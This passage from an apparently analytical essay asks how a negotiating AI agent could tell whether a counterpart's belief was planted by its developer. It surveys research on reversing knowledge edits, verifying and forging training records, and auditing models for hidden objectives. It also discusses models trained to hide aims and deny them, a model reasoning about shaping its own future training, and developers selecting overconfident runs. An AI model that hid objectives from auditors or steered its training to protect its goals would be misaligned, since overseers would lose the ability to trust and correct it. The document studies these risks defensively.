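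To learn what such corrections look like, the researchers made hundreds of edits. They put each edited matrix into the network, fed the network the same meaningless input every time, and trained some of its other weights until it output the answer the edit had inserted. After training on 600 examples, the network could output the inserted answer for edits it had never seen. It was right 99% of the time on GPT2-XL, a small and very old model, 96% on Llama 3 and 91% on Qwen2.5. Accuracy stayed above 85% for kinds of fact not included in the examples.

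This method recovers the new answer but not the question it belongs to. In the paper's example, an edit changes the chancellor of Germany from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz, and the trace would be the name "Friedrich Merz". That edit was a correct update, but an edit made to deceive would leave the same kind of trace, so even with a perfect reading of the weights, B would learn what somebody inserted but not why.

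Youssef and colleagues could also undo edits. They split the edited matrix into a sum of simple components, ordered by size. An edit has to be strong to override what the network had learned, so it tends to be in the largest components, and deleting those should bring the old answer back. At the best settings, this restored the original answer in 94% of cases on GPT2-XL, 80% on GPT-J and Llama 3, and just under 63% on Qwen2.5. Removing the new answer was easier than restoring the old one. When they deleted the most components, Llama 3 gave the edited answer 6% of the time and neither answer about one time in seven.

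Deleting the largest components also removes any honest updates stored there. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to remove only chosen edits by learning how far to shrink each entry within those components. In one test on GPT2-XL, the model's answers stayed the same for 74% of the edits it was meant to keep, compared with 21% when the components were deleted. The method works for a moderate number of edits, and the user has to supply a list of facts already known to be edited. B could use it to find out how A would bargain without believing in the rival buyer, but only if B already knew from another source that this belief was an edit.

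The old answer can also come back without any change to the weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) describe MEMENTO, a method that learns a short prefix to place before a question. They trained the prefix on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others. Across three models and five editing methods, the edited model with the prefix gave the same top answer as the unedited one for about 80% of the test facts. The prefix is a set of numbers that only someone with direct access to the network can feed in. A version in ordinary text, which B could paste into a conversation, recovered 49%.

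Learning the prefix required the unedited model, and anyone who has that model can ask it directly. The text version of the prefix is still useful to a counterpart that gets it from somebody else. But Baser and colleagues found that the prefix also improved factual recall in unedited models, by 54% relative to ordinary questioning, so if A changes its answer after reading the prefix, B can't conclude that anyone had edited A.

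A little context can sometimes bring back an answer that an edit had replaced. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the question. Llama 3 then returned to the old answer in over 70% of cases for two of the seven editing methods they tried. With another of the methods, plain fine-tuning on a single fact, it did so 49% of the time. They built the test set from cases known to show the effect, so reversion is presumably rarer in ordinary use.

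That is the closest this work comes to the case of A, whose belief came from training on thousands of documents. Such training can make small changes in many matrices at once and may not leave a single strong correction to find. None of the four papers shows that its method works on beliefs planted this way. Slocum and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that the methods would work, since beliefs planted by direct edits collapsed under a warning that document-trained beliefs survived.

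There may also be no earlier answer for B to recover. All four papers deal with questions the model had previously answered differently, such as who leads a country, but A had no opinion about this particular buyer before its extra training. Comparing A with an earlier version, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* did, would show that A's recent training dealt with rival buyers. But the earlier version is itself part of the training history, and B would have to get it from the developer.

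### Checking a record against the model

Suppose the developer hands over a training record and B wants to know whether this record produced this A. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call any procedure that can establish this a *proof of training data*. Theirs works roughly as follows:

1. The developer commits itself in advance to the random numbers that will determine the order of the data, so it can't search afterwards for a convenient order.
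2. It hands over the data, the code, the settings and copies of the model saved at intervals during training.
3. The verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training in them, and checks that the result lands close to the next saved copy.
4. The verifier also tests each saved copy on the data that supposedly came just before it. Models briefly overfit to what they have just seen, so a copy that does no better on that data than on other data probably never saw it.

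The third step can require only a close match, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) exploited this tolerance in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, which considers companies that are asked to delete someone's data and then say that their model never used it. Training proceeds in small batches, each of which changes the weights slightly, and a different batch can produce almost the same change. By searching for such substitutes, Thudi and colleagues could write a record that led to nearly the same weights without the data in question. They concluded that nobody can prove from the weights alone that a model has forgotten something, and that an auditor has to examine the process.

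Likewise, if two different sets of documents could have produced A's weights, no inspection of those weights can establish which set the developer used.

Baluta and colleagues (2023) showed in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that whether a training history can be forged depends on how much mismatch the verifier accepts. They examined saved copies of the kind earlier work had called forgeable and proved that no other data could have produced them exactly. The small errors that a forger relies on also grew into visible differences as training went on. A verifier who can repeat the calculation exactly is therefore much better placed to detect a forgery than one who has to allow for rounding. Thudi and colleagues also only replaced ordinary examples with other ordinary examples, in small image classifiers. Replacing several thousand documents about a rival buyer with documents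 that never mention one would be much harder, and might be impossible.

B's main problem is more likely to be that the record omits something. Suppose a long training run has 1,000 intervals and the planted documents all fall in one of them. If B can repeat only 50 intervals, chosen at random, it has a 5% chance of including the right one. But planting usually happens in a short extra stage at the end, and B could repeat all of that stage. The developer could get around this by starting the record late and presenting a model that already holds the belief as the starting point. B can prevent that if the record begins from a model whose weights were public before the negotiation was expected, such as one of the Apertus models, because the record then has to include everything done to the model afterwards.

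Even a complete proof of this kind covers only the data and the calculation, and only for the run that the developer chose to present. It doesn't show why anyone wanted those documents in the training data.

### What auditors find with the data and without it

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tests how much access to a training history helps auditors. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of pleasing the automated graders used in its training, even where the graders were wrong. They first trained it on synthetic documents that described invented grader errors as real, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model's hidden aim therefore rested on planted beliefs, much as A's refusal to take 5 does.

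Four teams that knew neither the aim nor the training method then had three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Their techniques included searching the data, provoking the model into odd behaviour, and breaking its activations down into more readable features. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find the aim.

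This is encouraging for history inspection, though four teams is a very small sample. The experiment also gave the weights and the data to the same teams, so the comparison can't show how much the data alone contributed. The data still contained the incriminating documents, which a developer selling an agent would have every reason to remove before handing it over. The checks described by Choi and colleagues matter for this reason.

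*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of cases, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, and don't admit to it when asked. The researchers had an AI agent investigate these models with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that use other models to generate many varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools for reading a model's internals sometimes helped, but less, and several tools that produced good evidence when tested separately didn't make the agent more successful. Hidden behaviours were easier to find in models that had learned them from synthetic documents than in models trained on examples of the behaviour. They were harder to find when the researchers had trained the model more thoroughly not to confess.

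A's developer used documents, so A may be one of the easier cases. But the investigator in *AuditBench* has to find out what a model is hiding, whereas B already knows that A believes there is a rival buyer and needs to find out why. An honestly mistaken A and a deliberately misled A could respond identically to every prompt the investigator tried, so progress on this kind of auditing won't necessarily help B distinguish them.

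### What outside evaluators could see in late 2026

B is unlikely to get any of this access itself. A developer won't open its files to everyone its agents bargain with, partly because competitors would read them too. An independent evaluator might inspect the history and tell B the result. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to give evaluators internal access for a different purpose, to assess whether their models are dangerous. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this access was needed because outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release, and such tests could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development.

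Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive access like an employee's. The team has six members, who have company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published a month earlier, says such access lets evaluators watch models take shape in training, follow the decisions about how the company builds them, and talk to staff. B would most want to know about the decisions and the conversations, because they could reveal a motive. The announcement adds that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

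An outside reviewer may see evidence that it isn't free to publish. Anthropic lists training information among the things that are too commercially sensitive for it to share publicly. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

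A counterpart could accept an arrangement like that. B can do without reading the documents if it gets a trustworthy answer to a narrow question, such as whether anyone commissioned material about rival buyers. An evaluator could give that answer without revealing anything else about the training.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms differ among them.

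- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. One of its questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. OpenAI's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, promise Apollo selected models and saved copies from training, relevant training data, and records of interventions in training.
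- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, by sampling saved copies and transcripts from it.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, some internal evaluations and many transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

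Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz argues that the programme as a whole falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree.

Apollo asks about incentives for subversion, and B would ask a similar question about incentives for overrating one's fallback. However, one of Apollo's terms would cause trouble in B's case. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Motives are often found in what people told each other rather than in the data, so an evaluator under these terms might know exactly why a developer had trained a belief but be able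 to publish only that it had asked for confirmation and not received it.

A more basic gap is that a laboratory's own records may not contain the documents about the rival buyer. Many companies that send agents into negotiations will have bought a model from a laboratory like OpenAI or Anthropic and trained it further, or just written it a prompt. If they added the documents at that stage, the laboratory's embedded evaluators wouldn't find them.

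### Four histories

Even with access to every file, B still has to interpret the training history. The refusal view's test is whether A would hold this belief if nobody ever yielded to it. This test gives a clear answer for some histories but not for others.

| How A came to overrate its fallback | Would B face this belief if nobody yielded to it? | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The developer planted it | No | The order for the documents, and which agents received them |
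| Training rewarded it, though nobody intended that | No | The rewards and the practice opponents |
| A steered its own training | It depends on what A was trying to achieve | A's reasoning during training |
| The developer kept the one run that turned out overconfident | No | The other runs, and the reason for the choice |

B can learn more about a developer's motive for planting a belief from which agents received it than from the wording of the order. The developer can describe the order innocently, as market background or test material, and may say that it thought the buyer was real. But a false belief in a fallback of 6 helps the developer only if the counterpart can read it, so a developer who wanted the concession would give the belief only to agents whose counterparts were going to inspect them. A developer who believed in the buyer would tell all its agents, whether or not they would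 be inspected.

When the belief came from rewards, there may be no suspicious document to find and no one who planted the belief deliberately. Rewarding A for its share of the deal is enough to push it towards overconfidence. An evaluator with the code could test this by repeating the training against practice opponents who never concede more to an agent with a planted belief than to an accurate one. If A doesn't become overconfident this time, the original overconfidence depended on opponents yielding. Repeating the training would be expensive for a large model, but it would show how A would have turned out under different conditions, which B can't test for a human negotiator's upbringing.

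Refusing a developer gives it a reason to change the rewards, which it can do but won't have a reason to do while it keeps getting deals at 8. It may also not know about the problem until somebody refuses. Some people will still find it harsh to refuse a developer who meant no harm.

The third history used to be only a thought experiment. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that this model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Nothing in this suggests that GLM-5.3 has tried to give itself a useful false belief. But a model that can reason this way could in principle act during training to make its successor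 more confident about its fallback.

If it did so because confident negotiators win concessions, the belief fails the test, and the principal is the earlier version of A. If it was protecting what it took to be its developer's honest view of the market, the belief passes. The data and rewards could be identical in both cases. Only the model's reasoning at the time would differ, and the finished A might not have access to it. B would depend on somebody having kept the transcripts, and on the model having reasoned in words an evaluator can follow. Apollo is asking a related question at OpenAI, whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable.

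The last history is the hardest to catch. All twenty candidates were trained on honest evidence, and the developer sends out one that believes in the rival buyer. B could repeat that agent's whole training run, reach the same weights and find nothing wrong. The agent would hold its belief whether or not anybody yielded, because the belief was an accident. But if nobody yielded, it wouldn't be negotiating with B, since the developer chose it for the concessions. The test has to cover the choice of agent as well as the formation of the belief, or developers could use selection to do everything that planting does and still pass the test.

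It comes surprisingly close. In the earlier example, an honest learner had a 0.9 probability of coming to believe in the buyer if the buyer existed, and a 0.1 probability if not. B's initial estimate was 0.2. These numbers change quickly if the developer can pick from several runs whose errors are independent.

| Number of runs the developer could choose from | Chance that at least one believes in a buyer who doesn't exist | B's estimate that the buyer exists, after meeting a believer |
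|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

With twenty runs, A's belief provides almost no evidence, even though nobody has distorted the training. Two runs are enough to bring B below 0.6, the point at which it should stop conceding if the developer can restore an accurate agent. The real effect should be smaller, because runs on the same data will often produce the same mistakes. A developer could offset that by varying the data slightly between runs, and each variation would look reasonable on its own.

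To detect selection, B needs to know how many runs there were and why the developer chose this one. Medical researchers faced a similar problem when unfavourable trials went unpublished, and they responded by registering trials before they began. Developers could likewise register training runs with a neutral body that counterparts trust. An evaluator inside the company might also notice the other nineteen agents, but this check would be considerably weaker if the terms let the company choose which models and copies the evaluator sees. Accounting for all the computing power a developer has used might expose large hidden runs, but further training of an existing model can use too little to be noticed.

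### What a wrong refusal costs

These checks will sometimes be wrong, and B may refuse an A whose buyer is real. In that case A's fallback is 6, the fair split is 8–2, and B should take its 2. If B wrongly suspects planting and follows the 5/8 rule, it accepts five times in eight and averages 1.25, a loss of 0.75. A's side also loses 0.75, averaging 7.25 instead of 8. If B always refuses, each side loses 2.

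Whether B should run this risk depends on how common distorters are. Suppose that one in ten of the agents who would come to B believing they have a fallback of 6 was made by a developer who plants beliefs for profit. The others are innocent, either right about the buyer or honestly mistaken. Suppose also that the prospect of refusal would lead half of the distorters to send an accurate agent instead, and that B would split the 10 units evenly with that agent.

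If B can't inspect any histories and doesn't know A's true fallback, it could apply the 5/8 rule to every such agent. Compared with always conceding, B would then gain an average of about 0.11 units per meeting from deterrence but lose about 0.68 from wrongly refusing innocent agents, so it would do much better to concede to everyone. Applying the rule to everyone makes sense only if deterred distorters would make up more than a fifth of all these agents. If half of distorters are deterred, more than two in five agents would have to be distorters to begin with.

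Inspecting training history changes this, even if the inspection is far from perfect. Suppose an evaluator recognises three out of four planted beliefs. As before, B has to accept slightly less than half of the deals it suspects, so it loses about 1 unit for each innocent agent it suspects.

| Share of innocent agents the evaluator wrongly suspects | B's average gain per meeting, compared with always conceding |
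|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about +0.07 |
| 1 in 8 | 0 |
| 1 in 4 | about −0.11 |

So with one distorter in ten, B can tolerate an evaluator that wrongly suspects up to one innocent agent in eight. An evaluator that suspected every agent trained on documents about rival buyers would probably exceed that rate, because an honest developer whose agent has a real buyer will also have given it documents about that buyer. The evaluator has to check whether the documents are true, or who wanted them and why.

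On these figures, honest developers also have a reason to cooperate. If B applies the 5/8 rule unless an inspection clears the agent, a developer with a real buyer loses 0.75 units on every deal for which it can't prove its case, so it should be willing to pay up to that much for an inspection. Clearance is worth more to the developer of an honestly mistaken A, about 3 units, because its failed deals leave it with nothing. A false certificate is worth the same 3 units to a developer who planted the belief, four times what a true one is worth to a developer with a real buyer, so whoever issues the certificates should expect some developers to try to buy one they haven't earned.
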